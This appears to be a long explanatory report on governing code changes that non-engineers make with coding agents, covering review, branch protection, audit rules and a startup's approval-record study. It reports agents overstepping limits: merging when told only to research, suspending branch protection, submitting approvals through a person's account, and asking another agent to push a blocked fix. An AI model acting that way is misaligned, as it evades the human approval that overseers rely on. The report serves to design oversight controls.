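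The automated tests run first. One fails because the agent changed the date format and another page relied on the old one. Tests are good at catching damage to existing behavior if someone has written a test for it. They are weaker on new behavior because the agent usually writes the tests for the button it added, and if it misunderstood the request, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

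After the agent fixes the dates, a security scan checks the change for saved passwords, risky patterns and outside components with known flaws. It flags an outdated spreadsheet component, which the agent replaces. A scan usually can't determine who should see which data, because that depends on the company's rules.

An AI reviewer then comments that the download fails for customers who have no invoices, and suggests clearer names in two places. AI reviewers can find logic errors that no test covers, but they miss many. They can apply a company's rules only if someone has written them down.

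The code owner, an engineer on the billing team, now reads the change. She notices that the spreadsheet contains every column of the invoice table, including one that holds staff notes such as "always pays late, phone first". The manager never saw any notes because that column was empty for the invented customer, and nothing in the code marks them as private. The engineer spots the problem because she knows the data, but she could easily have missed it in a change of 2,000 lines.

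Merging can create new faults. While the export was in review, another engineer changed how the software stores discounts. Each change works alone, but together they produce wrong totals. Rerunning the tests on the combined version catches this if at least one test checks totals.

Some faults appear only after release. For example, a new button for downloading invoices might slow the site for everyone when a customer with 60,000 invoices uses it. Earlier checks would miss this if they used only smaller accounts. With a staged release, engineers can find the problem while only a few customers have the button.

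### Keeping newcomers in low-risk code

These checks protect the product only if nobody can skip them, so the company needs branch protection. GitHub's advice on introducing AI coding tools is to require a pull request and at least one approval for every important branch. Companies should also block force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. Another rule cancels an approval when someone adds new code. Without it, an agent could change the export after the billing engineer had approved it. They can also require scan results before a merge.

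Code-owner rules then make some parts of the code harder to change than others. A file in the repository lists folders and their code owners, and GitHub automatically asks the owners for a review when a pull request touches their folder. The invoicing company might use these rules:

| Part of the code | Who must approve | What a non-engineer's agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Help text and translations | Any engineer | Propose any change |
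| Account page | The billing team | Propose small changes |
| Stored billing settings, login and permissions | The team that owns the folder | Nothing, so the employee files a request |
| Agent instructions, test setup and the list of code owners | The platform team | Nothing |

Code-owner rules alone don't stop anyone from proposing a change. To enforce the last two rows, the company needs an automatic check that fails when a non-engineer's pull request touches those folders. Under these rules, the agent could have relabeled the reminder switch but couldn't have reversed the meaning of the stored setting.

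The last row is easy to forget, but a pull request that edits the list of code owners could remove the billing team as an owner of its own folder. In separate guidance on governing agents, GitHub recommends human review for changes to agents' instruction files, because one edit can affect many later sessions.

The folder a file is in is only a rough guide to the risk of changing it. Even an edit to help text can be risky. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" on the refund page, for example, changes what the organization promises every customer. An engineer may approve that edit without knowing the refund policy, so someone from the team that handles refunds should check it too.

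### epilot's 40 merged pull requests

In *Our Entire Company Ships Code Now*, Kuosmanen describes what happened when epilot, which sells software to energy companies, let non-engineers change its product. In February, he opened all 219 of the company's repositories to product managers, designers, and project, customer-success and support staff. The company has more than 40 engineers and no separate platform team.

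Staff worked in a prepared cloud environment that contained a copy of every repository, so they didn't have to set up their own computers. They could also ask for changes by tagging Claude in shared Slack channels, where engineers could see each request and step in. Every pull request produced a link to a live preview. The agents could also search a knowledge base of the company's coding conventions and business terms. Kuosmanen ran three one-hour introductions, one each for design, support, and sales and marketing staff. The product managers didn't need one because their engineering teams had already invited them.

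Over 60 days, 11 non-engineers had 40 pull requests merged, out of 629 for the whole company. Some changes were small, such as portal settings and prompts to name a new workflow. Native speakers also made 116 improvements to German translations. Other changes were complete features. A product manager built automatic tagging for uploaded files, which he had specified three months earlier, and a colleague in sales and marketing added pivot tables that customers now use.

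One product manager made 13 of the 40 changes. Product managers often work closely with engineers, and Kuosmanen doesn't break the total down by job, so it's hard to tell how well people without that experience did.

A success rate also can't be calculated from the non-engineers' 40 merged pull requests, because Kuosmanen doesn't report how many pull requests were rejected by reviewers, needed major corrections or were later reversed by engineers. Nor does he report how much time reviewers spent. Even the non-engineers' 6.4% share of merges is uncertain. He says epilot deploys more than 150 times a week, which would be almost 1,300 deployments in 60 days, about twice the 629 merges he counts. One merge may trigger several deployments, or the 629 may leave out some changes.

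The one serious lapse came a few weeks in, when a non-engineer bypassed the automated checks and deployed code to production without review. It did no damage, but Kuosmanen writes, "We got lucky." From the first day, epilot had confined agents to sandboxes, kept them away from customer data and ruled out deployment outside its automated pipeline. But the employee had full push access to GitLab, where the company keeps its code, and the limits on agents didn't restrict that account.

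Afterward, epilot removed the shortcut. Non-engineers and agents can now only create pull requests, which engineers review and merge. Kuosmanen advises other companies to restrict push and merge rights before opening access, which takes almost no effort and would have prevented the lapse.

### Monaco's automated rules

Another software company, Monaco, tries to give its reviewers less to check. Monaco's *Scaling Engineering Contributions* explains that the company's specialists define patterns for the code, then enforce them with lint rules, which are automatic checks on how code is written. One rule limits each interface file to a single component and its supporting parts, so the code looks the same whoever directed the agent. Other checks restrict which parts of the program can use which others. When a reviewer comments on style, one Monaco engineer looks for a way to turn the comment into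 a lint rule.

Monaco gives its agents written guidance on matters of judgment, such as labeling a button "Delete Campaign" instead of "Delete". An AI reviewer, Devin, applies this guidance to every new pull request before a human specialist examines it. Such guidance might have improved the label on the reminder switch, but it wouldn't have revealed that the agent had reversed the stored setting.

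Monaco's designers and product managers write production code this way, but the company doesn't say how many changes they make or how many go wrong. Monaco and epilot are both describing their own practices, and epilot's post is also a recruitment advertisement. Companies whose experiments failed are less likely to write about them. The two accounts are useful descriptions of working arrangements but poor evidence of how well those arrangements would work elsewhere.

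### How many hours review takes

epilot's figures allow a rough estimate of the reviewing that non-engineers create. Forty pull requests from 11 people over 60 days is about 0.061 per person per day. If 300 people worked at that rate, roughly the number of weekly users Intercom had after a month, they would open about 18 pull requests a day. At an assumed 20 minutes each, reviewers would spend about six hours a day on them:

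300 × 0.061 × 20 minutes ≈ 364 minutes

The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Pull requests a day | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 18 | 6.1 |
| 10 minutes each | 18 | 3.0 |
| One hour each | 18 | 18.2 |
| Two reviewers for each | 18 | 12.1 |
| All work falls on weekdays | 25 | 8.5 |
| Reviewers reject one in three | 27 | 9.1 |
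| Rate based on the 50 people with access | 4 | 1.3 |

The bottom row matters most because the original rate covers only people who got at least one change merged. epilot gave agents to more than 50 non-engineers, and most of them merged nothing. Many of Intercom's weekly users were probably making reports or pages instead of changing the product, and some were engineers. A company that expects 300 people to use agents might therefore get closer to four pull requests a day than 18, at least at first.

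The burden of six hours of review a day depends on who shares it. Split evenly, it would take about a minute each for Intercom's 300 to 400 engineers, or 36 minutes each for a group of ten. But the work won't spread evenly, because code-owner rules send it to particular teams. If half of the 18 pull requests touched billing and the billing team had three reviewers, each would spend an hour a day reviewing them.

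Some of the time engineers spend reviewing these changes replaces time they would have spent building them. An engineer who reviews an invoice export for 20 minutes no longer has to build it, which might have taken a day. But if engineers would never have gotten around to building the export, the 20 minutes is extra work.

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, many of them recruited through open-source projects. Among respondents, 77.8% reported an increase in pull requests needing review since agent-made pull requests became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The survey didn't separate changes directed by non-engineers from other agent-made changes.

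Companies can reduce the review load by restricting who submits pull requests, how many they submit, and what they contain. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) analyzes 44 documents that take a position on the future of pull requests, 12 of which favor restricting who may submit one. GitHub can cap the number of open pull requests from users who lack write access, with exceptions for trusted contributors. A company could allow each non-engineer two open pull requests at a time, which would push people to finish one change before starting another. Two of the documents suggest that outsiders submit a prompt instead of code. A support manager, for example, would write the request, and an engineer would direct the agent and be responsible for the result.

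### When neither author nor reviewer wrote the code

When the author of a change can answer questions about it, the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. If a support manager submits a change written by a coding agent and can't say why the agent changed some dates, the reviewer has to work out the reason.

A reviewer could ask an agent to explain a change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection of code, partly because they can give more detailed explanations on demand than a busy senior engineer would. This is plausible for what the code does, since an agent can read it, but less convincing for why an earlier session chose one design over another. If nobody kept a record of that session, an agent can only suggest a likely reason.

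Rahman and colleagues' respondents didn't object to agent-made changes as such, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, checks beyond the automated tests, a contributor who responds, and someone to own the code after the merge. The researchers call the lack of these things "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to make up for it.

Our support manager can meet most of these conditions. She can keep the pull request small, explain it, test the change on realistic accounts and reply the same day. She can't maintain the code, so the billing team has to agree to own it. If the team doesn't want to, it should reject the pull request even if the code works.

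A written record can answer some of the questions a reviewer would otherwise ask the author. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that pull requests rejected for a poor design often gave no reason for that design. It recommends attaching a "confidence card" with the agent's plan, its main assumptions, the alternatives it considered and any unusual cases it identified. A company could also have the manager list what must not change for customers. The card may contain the agent's mistakes, but it gives the reviewer specific claims to check.

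A test the reviewer can run is better still, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or explanation. For the export, a test could create an invoice with a staff note and check that the note doesn't appear in the spreadsheet. The manager could suggest that test without reading any code, once she knows the notes are in the same table.

Vendors now sell some of these substitutes. *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company* (McLachlan, 2026) announces a product for this kind of contributor from Replit, which makes coding agents. The agent tests its change in the running application, supplies video evidence and makes the corrections that reviewers request. Engineers should then not have to set up the application just to see a button work. But a video shows only the cases the agent tried, and one made with the invented customer would have shown an empty notes column.

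In its guidance on agents, GitHub treats the person who started the agent as the first reviewer and co-author of its work, and says the approver shares responsibility for the result. This makes sense when that person is an engineer, but the support manager can review only how the export behaves, so the billing engineer is the first to review the code itself. If the engineer then directs the agent to rewrite half of it, she becomes an author too, and another engineer should approve it.

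### How people review agents' pull requests

Most research on this subject uses public GitHub projects, where researchers rarely know the job of the person who directed the agent. Many of these people were probably programmers, so the findings may not apply to non-engineers.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-made pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-made ones. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent, while the comparable figure for human-made pull requests was 21.5%.

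Whether those 40.1% count as reviewed depends on how researchers define a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether the person who started the agent counts as the author. A non-engineer who can't read the code hasn't reviewed it, even if she tested the preview carefully.

Studies also conflict on how much discussion agents' pull requests receive. Agarwal and colleagues found less than for human ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones. Automated comments may explain part of the difference, since bots can comment on a change that no person has read. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-made pull requests,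 or 22%, had review comments. Reviewers can approve without commenting, so the rest may still have been reviewed.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which most of Claude Code's pull requests were merged, but nearly half of them only after human revision. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was a poor indicator of the quality of the code that followed. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that characteristics of the submitter were the strongest predictors of a merge, for both humans and agents. Experienced people may submit better changes, or reviewers may trust familiar names. Either way, epilot's 40 merges show that engineers accepted the changes, but they are weaker evidence of quality than a record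 of how the code performed afterward.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

AI review could take work off engineers if it caught enough mistakes. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CR-Bench-v2* with real bugs from open-source projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then had AI systems review that pull request. The two best systems, one using GPT-5.2 and the other GPT-5-mini, critiqued and revised their own reviews. Each found about a third of the known bugs in 174 test cases. They did better on the most serious bugs, where the GPT-5.2 system found 46% and the GPT-5-mini system found 49%.

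Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were would think it was doing well. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing a reviewer on known bugs before relying on it, which a company can do with old mistakes from its own repository.

Finding a third of the bugs is better than it sounds, because every bug in the test came from a change that a project had accepted. Human reviewers, if there were any, had missed all of them. The models tested are no longer the newest, and current ones may find more. However, the researchers used an AI model to exclude bugs that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code change. The private notes in the invoice export are that kind of fault, so the test provides little evidence of how often an AI reviewer would catch them.

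If an AI reviewer caught ten of 30 faulty changes, a person would still need to stop the other 20. Pereira and colleagues therefore advise using AI reviewers to help people review changes, but not to decide what merges. The choice of model also matters. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a test of AI review over several rounds of corrections, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were fairly balanced, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 flagged too little and missed many defects.

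*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) compared merge rates for agent-made pull requests by type of reviewer. Among pull requests that received comments but no formal decision, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. The paper also classed most of the AI comments on abandoned pull requests as noise. These results don't show that AI review caused the lower merge rate, because maintainers may have ignored changes they didn't want, leaving only a bot's comments. The most common "AI reviewer" on the abandoned changes was GitHub's security scanner, which doesn't attempt a full review.

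According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), GitHub's reviewer agent can approve code changes, while Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any. A company that requires one approval should check that an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count, and needs proof that a person made the decision. Otherwise a non-engineer's change could reach customers without anyone having read it.

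### The disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

Companies also have to decide how senior a reviewer must be. In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the report, which cited an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The outages were separate from the AWS disruption in December.

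Amazon denied introducing a new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the outages involved such a tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

News outlets have reported on two other internal documents, neither of which confirms the rule. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that a document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, according to the Financial Times, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported on a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site.

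NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day Amazon program for about 335 critical systems that required engineers to document each change and have two people review it. As described, the program applied to all code changes on those systems, regardless of the engineer's seniority or use of AI. If that account is right, Amazon could have tightened reviews and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI-assisted work. The evidence for a seniority rule is one newspaper's account of an email, which Amazon contradicts, so other companies shouldn't cite such a rule as Amazon's policy.

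All of these reports concern engineers. For a non-engineer's change, the reviewer's knowledge of the affected system probably matters more than their rank, since a senior engineer from another team might not know about the staff notes in the invoice table. Adding a second reviewer would double the hours in the earlier estimate, which is easier to justify for login and payments than for translations. According to the documents NDTV cites, an outage on March 5 followed a change deployed without the formal approval process. Requiring a second reviewer wouldn't have prevented that, because the change never went to any reviewer.

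## Recording who approved a change

Months after the billing engineer approves the invoice export, an auditor may ask the company to prove that she did. By then she may have forgotten the change, so the company has to rely on its records. These usually show which account approved a change, but if agents work through people's accounts, the records don't show whether a person or an agent approved it.

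### What auditors ask of change management

Companies that handle other businesses' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses their controls for the benefit of customers. The auditor applies criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1 in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) covers change management, or how an organization authorizes, tests, approves and records changes to its systems.

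The criterion is a single sentence, followed by "points of focus" that describe what a sound procedure usually includes. For the invoice export, someone with authority would accept the support manager's request before the agent starts building. The company would then track, document and test the change, and have someone approve it before release. In a "type 2" report, the auditor also tests whether the company's controls worked throughout a set period, so one well-documented change isn't enough.

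CC8.1 covers changes to data as well as software. Turning reminders back on for 300 customers therefore counts as a change, even if the support manager's agent does it with one database command. A company that keeps records only of pull requests would have no record of this change to show the auditor.

The criterion doesn't prescribe pull requests, a second reviewer or any other specific evidence, and AICPA doesn't require an assessment of every point of focus. A later revision left the criteria unchanged and added two points of focus on change management, about software patches and resilience, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). This flexibility isn't a good reason to skip independent approval. In *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the audit firm Wolf & Company reads the revised guidance as making it critical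 that nobody can approve or test their own work. A company without a second approver should expect to explain what else would stop an unauthorized change.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (European Commission, 2024) sets technology rules for banks and other financial firms in the European Union. Article 17 requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. The firm must document the change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome, and have a way to reverse it if it fails. Article 17 doesn't specify how many people must approve a change, what form an approval takes or how closely an approver must read the code.

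The regulation's rules on developing and testing systems also apply, in proportion to the risk, to systems that staff outside the technology department build or manage. They therefore cover a trader at an EU bank who has an agent build a tool to monitor client trades, even though he isn't an engineer. The regulation also requires firms to limit shared accounts and make sure they can always identify who did what, which is hard if the trader and his agent use the same account.

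### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person may both make and approve a sensitive change. Under this rule, an employee who wants to alter payment software to send money to his own account needs an accomplice. The rule also helps catch honest mistakes if the approver understands the change well enough to notice them.

Software usually enforces this rule by comparing accounts. If the support manager's agent opens a pull request through her account, GitHub won't count her approval. But if the agent has its own account, the agent is the author and the manager's account counts as a second one, so she could approve a change she requested, which the EU rule forbids. According to *Who Approved This?*, GitHub prevents this for its own coding agent by not counting the requester's approval. A company that uses another agent needs an equivalent rule.

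The check can also fail on the approver's side. A colleague's agent could review the export and approve it through the colleague's account. GitHub would then record two people, even if only the manager knew about the change.

### Emergency changes

Suppose the export starts showing customers each other's invoices on a Saturday. Waiting until Monday for a code owner would do more harm than skipping the usual review. CC8.1's points of focus include a process for urgent changes. The European Commission requires safeguards for making such changes, and documentation, assessment and approval afterward.

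An engineer on call could declare an emergency, record the reason and release a fix with a credential that expires after an hour. On Monday, the billing team would examine the fix and approve or reverse it. The record should include the times of both the release and the review so that nobody mistakes Monday's approval for one given before the release.

The support manager should be able to report an emergency but not declare one, because if she could declare one, she could use the emergency route to release her own changes. The company could still set up a switch in advance that lets her turn off the export. This would stop the leak within seconds, and she wouldn't need an agent.

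A company should also count how often staff use the emergency route. Three times in a year is plausible, but 30 times in a month suggests that they are using it to avoid review.

### The Bashi AI study

Bashi AI is a London startup that makes credit-analysis software for credit funds. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit when its technical lead, Adam Bashi, examined its approval records for *Who Approved This?*, the paper that reported the October 2026 findings on AI approvals. The engineering team was Bashi and two software engineers, and all three used coding agents.

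Bashi ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals in his name, and another ran the merges. None of the agents had its own GitHub account.

The study covers 786 pull requests merged from July 21 to October 16, 2026. Bashi associates 657 of them with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line crediting the agent as co-author. He attributed the other 428 to agents because his account had opened them. The inference seems sound, because an agent had issued the opening command in 330 of the 342 cases he could check against session transcripts. Of the remaining pull requests, 63 came from a bot that updates outside components, and 66 were unmarked and came from the engineers' accounts. Some of those 66 may also have involved agents.

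Bashi searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approved or merged a pull request, then matched each command to an event on GitHub to find out who had acted. He checked 30 matches by hand, and 29 were correct. The session files went back only to September 14, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

### A test for each merge

Bashi's test of a merge has two conditions, both of which must be true before the merge happens:

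- An account other than the author's has approved the exact revision that merges, and the approval still stands.
- The latest run of the required check on that same revision has finished and passed.

A revision is the state of the code after a particular saved change. Suppose the billing engineer has had the staff notes removed from the invoice export and then approves it:

| Time | Event | Revision |
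|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent submits the export without the staff notes | A |
| 10:06 | The tests pass | A |
| 10:30 | The billing engineer approves | A |
| 11:00 | The manager asks for a clearer column heading, and the agent also puts the notes back | B |
| 11:06 | The tests pass | B |
| 11:10 | The export merges | B |

The merge fails the test because the engineer's approval was stale: she approved revision A, and the company merged revision B. Someone skimming the record would miss this, because an approval and a passing check both came before the merge. The merge would have passed if she had approved revision B at 11:08. Approving it at 11:20 would have been too late, and the merge would also have failed if the tests on B had finished at 11:12.

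Branch protection can enforce these conditions, so every merge to a protected branch should pass the test. Running the test separately reveals merges where protection was off or didn't apply. Testing all 786 pull requests took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough for a company to repeat the test every week.

The table gives Bashi AI's results, excluding the bot's pull requests.

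| Period in 2026 | Merges | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, July 21 to September 27 | 391 | 103 | 26% |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 69% |
| Enforced, October 3 to 16, all branches | 273 | 267 | 98% |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 100% |

The setup period's low score came mostly from missing approvals, since the required check had passed before 379 of the 391 merges. Administrators could still merge without approval then, so doing so didn't break the rules.

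In the transition period, the team suspended the rule for some merges, mostly during a security emergency. Of the 18 merges that failed the test, 14 received approval afterward and four never did. Bashi expects an auditor to treat these two groups differently, because approval after the fact can be part of a legitimate emergency procedure. Four of the 18 had also not passed the required check, but the merge script misread the results and the company's change log listed the check as passing. A log written by the same script that performs the merge is therefore weak evidence that the merge was sound.

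The six failures in the enforced period all occurred outside the main branch. Agents had built one large change as a chain of eight pull requests, and one agent merged seven of them into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the revision of the next pull request, so six were merged with stale approvals and before their checks had started. This broke no rule, because the company protected only its main and production branches. The combined change then needed a new approval and a passing check before it could be merged into the main branch. But GitHub attributes all seven merges to Bashi.

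Canceling stale approvals makes more work for reviewers. During the transition and enforced periods, GitHub canceled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. Only 26 of these cancellations followed new commits added on top of the approved version; the rest came from updating or rewriting the branch. One engineer described approving an unchanged version again as "close to zero effort". Spending so little effort is reasonable if nothing has changed, but GitHub records the approval the same way as one that followed an hour of review.

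### The 71 approvals

All 263 merges into the main branch in the enforced period passed the test. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. Only Bashi's account had approved the other 71 (27%), and an agent session had submitted each of those approvals.

The two engineers' accounts opened 78 of the pull requests that merged into the main branch in this period. The 71 pull requests made up most of these, and only seven of the 78 had an approval from the other engineer. Of the 71, 57 also had an agent marker on the change. For these 57, GitHub shows one person making the change and another approving it, although agents helped make the change and submitted the approval.

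The study found 71 approvals whose decider is unknown, not 71 missing human decisions. Bashi had made some of the decisions himself and asked a session to submit them, and he had left others to the session. He didn't record which were which, and the transcripts don't show it, so he may have considered most of them carefully or hardly any.

A random sample of 20 of the 263 merges would include about five that relied on an approval submitted by an agent, but the auditor, too, would find no reason in GitHub's records to question them. Bashi expects the auditor to concentrate on merges that reached production. By the end of the study, these included 43 of the 71 merges with agent-submitted approvals.

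Bashi couldn't confirm that the other 192 merges rested on human judgment either, because he had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he surveyed both engineers. One has agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides. The decision is still made by a human, but it depends on what the agents noticed. The other engineer reported reading more of the code.

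The engineer who uses review agents also approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes, because a condition written in an approval doesn't block a merge.

Written rules didn't reliably control the agents. In August, an agent told only to research and report merged two pull requests. Bashi's team wrote 45 standing corrections for agents between September 21 and October 8. Software enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, but the other 35 existed only as text for agents to read in later sessions. Bashi classified the corrections with an AI model's help, and no second person checked the results, so these numbers are approximate.

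### How far the findings apply

The study covers one startup, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Bashi studied his own process, chose which incidents to record and managed both engineers he surveyed. He also used Claude to help analyze the data and write the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence. In his favor, he published findings that are awkward for his company shortly before an audit, and he could check most of them against GitHub's records.

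The 27% figure depends on Bashi's choice to have a session submit his approvals, so it isn't an estimate for other companies. But on any team where an agent can use an approver's account, GitHub's approval record won't show whether the approver or the agent decided.

Everyone who directed an agent at Bashi AI was an engineer, so applying the study to support or finance staff is an inference. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a closer case, in which an operator with no formal software training used coding agents to build and run a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Agents wrote and reviewed the code, but she had to inspect each change in a private test version and approve it before it reached production. Building software had become a large part of her work, so she isn't quite like a support manager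 who changes one switch.

Her case has almost the opposite weakness. The company could know who made the final decision, but she couldn't judge the code by reading it, and she had requested the changes herself. A record of her approval would prove that a person made the decision, but not that the person was independent.

She also depended on automated checks, some of which were misleading. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned results. If two of ten checks never start and the other eight pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 100%. An approval record should therefore list the checks the company expected to run as well as those that passed.

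Ferris and Bonilla relied on project records and two interviews with the operator, and they don't claim that her method reduced defects. She had faults put back into the software to see whether the tests caught them, a habit that would still suit other non-engineers because it doesn't require reading the tests.

### Reserving approval for people

Bashi proposes giving agents their own identities, letting only people hold the credentials that approve changes, and keeping agents away from the settings that control merges. He hadn't put these measures in place when he finished the paper, so it has no evidence of how well they work.

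Separate identities aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The company therefore needs a rule about which approvals count. It can list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. Agents can still comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule.

The company must also ensure that only people can use those code owners' accounts. An agent could use the billing engineer's account if it runs on a laptop where she has stayed signed in. To prevent this, the company could run agents on separate machines or require the engineer to confirm each approval with a physical security key. A note from the agent that "the billing engineer agreed" isn't enough as evidence of her approval, because the agent could write it without asking her.

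Human approval wouldn't have taken Bashi very long. Seventy-one approvals in two weeks is about five a day, so at ten minutes each he would have spent about 50 minutes a day on them. Larger companies have more changes but usually also more people who can approve them.

Agents should not be able to change the approval rules. Bashi's account could change branch protection, so an agent working through it could suspend the rule it was supposed to follow, and in the transcripts, agents sometimes did. Only a few people should be able to change these settings, from accounts that no agent uses. The EU's rules on changes also cover "security parameters", which plausibly include branch protection, so an EU bank should probably have someone independent approve any change to it. The company also needs a history of these changes, because GitHub's settings show only the current rules.

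An agent without approval rights may still be able to ask another agent for help. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates software failures. It could read logs, write documents and post messages, but it couldn't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged a second agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. When a company decides what an agent may do, it has to consider which other agents will act on that agent's requests.

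### Approvals given openly by an agent

A company may decide that some changes don't need a person's approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that the company's AI reviewer can give an approval that counts toward a repository's requirement. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain folders. New commits cancel the AI's approval just as they cancel a person's.

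Letting an agent approve changes under its own account is more honest than having it approve through someone else's, because the record shows that software gave the approval. The invoicing company might allow this for translations but not for billing. A SOC 2 auditor could accept the arrangement if the company explained the risk and its other controls. Article 17 doesn't address whether an AI reviewer is independent of the people who requested and made the change, so an EU bank would have to argue that it is.

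Anthropic's guide to reorganizing software development says separation of duties still holds because the agent that wrote the code can't approve it. The Bashi AI study shows that this isn't enough by itself, because a different agent session can approve the change through a person's account. The guide also recommends requiring a human code owner's approval, which solves the problem only if no agent can use the code owner's credentials.

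Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a looser arrangement inside the company. Some code always needs human approval. Agents can approve changes to other code, and the company logs the reasoning behind each approval and has people review a sample weighted toward higher risk. In the March 2026 post cited in *Who Approved This?*, Anthropic's review agents approved nothing, so the practice may have changed or the two accounts may refer to different systems.

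Sampling can reveal a pattern of bad approvals but will miss many individual ones. If people review one approval in 20 at random and ten are bad, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is about 40%:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Clinton doesn't give Anthropic's sampling rate, but weighting the sample toward risky changes should improve the odds of catching a fault. Even so, a fault can reach customers before a post-merge review finds it. That risk is acceptable for a misspelled label but not for a change that exposes invoices.

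### What to record for each change

A complete record of the invoice export might look like this:

| Question | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | The support manager, March 2 | Her written request |
| Who authorized the work? | The product owner, March 3 | Acceptance of the request, before the agent started |
| What made the change? | The coding agent, in session 418, for the support manager | The agent's own account |
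| Did the tests pass? | All 212 expected tests, on revision B | The test system |
| Who accepted how it works? | The support manager, using three test customers | Her account |
| Who approved the code? | The billing engineer, on revision B | Her account, which no agent can use |
| Who released it? | The release manager, March 5 | The deployment system |

A pull request alone would not cover the first two rows, because it usually appears after the agent has written the code. Anthropic suggests keeping a non-engineer's written proposal in a repository, whose history records the proposal's author, date and the product owner's decision. This gives the auditor evidence of authorization before development. The AICPA lists authorization separately from approval in its points of focus.

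The table has separate rows for the manager and the engineer because the manager accepted how the download works, while the engineer accepted the code and the data it exposes. If the record contained only "approved by two people", an auditor might think that two people had checked the code. The engineer could make the approval more informative by adding a short statement such as "I checked which invoice columns customers can see".

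The company can ask the same questions about a change made directly to data. For the reminder settings, the record would identify the script that made the change, the number of records it altered and the person who approved the exact list of 287 customers.

The logging format proposed by Kainan and Hershman could link agent sessions to the finished code. A digital signature would reveal any later alteration of the record, but it wouldn't prove that the original entries were true or complete. The format requires the name of an accountable owner, but naming a human reviewer is optional. In Kainan and Hershman's example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. A company could therefore have a valid signature on every record without any separation of duties.

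The company also has to keep these records long enough for audits. If an audit covers six months and Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, most of the transcripts will be gone before the auditor asks for them. The company should copy the transcripts to a store that agents can't edit and restrict who can read them, since they may contain customer data or passwords.

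## When the person directing the agent is an executive

The billing engineer can send back the support manager's invoice export without much awkwardness. Sending back a change from the chief executive is harder because she can order the engineer to approve it or, at many companies, merge it herself.

### Authority, permission and skill

Suppose the chief executive of the invoicing company has a call tomorrow morning with a large customer that is threatening to leave. She decides to offer it 20% off and asks a coding agent to apply the discount. She has the authority to cut the price. She also has permission to use the billing system, since she was its first user and nobody removed her administrator account. The agent finds the customer's price in a shared record called a price plan and lowers it by 20%. Another 139 customers are on the same plan, so they get the discount too.

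She would need to know how the software stores prices to catch this, and she doesn't learn that from running the company. The billing engineer knows how prices are stored but has no authority to offer discounts.

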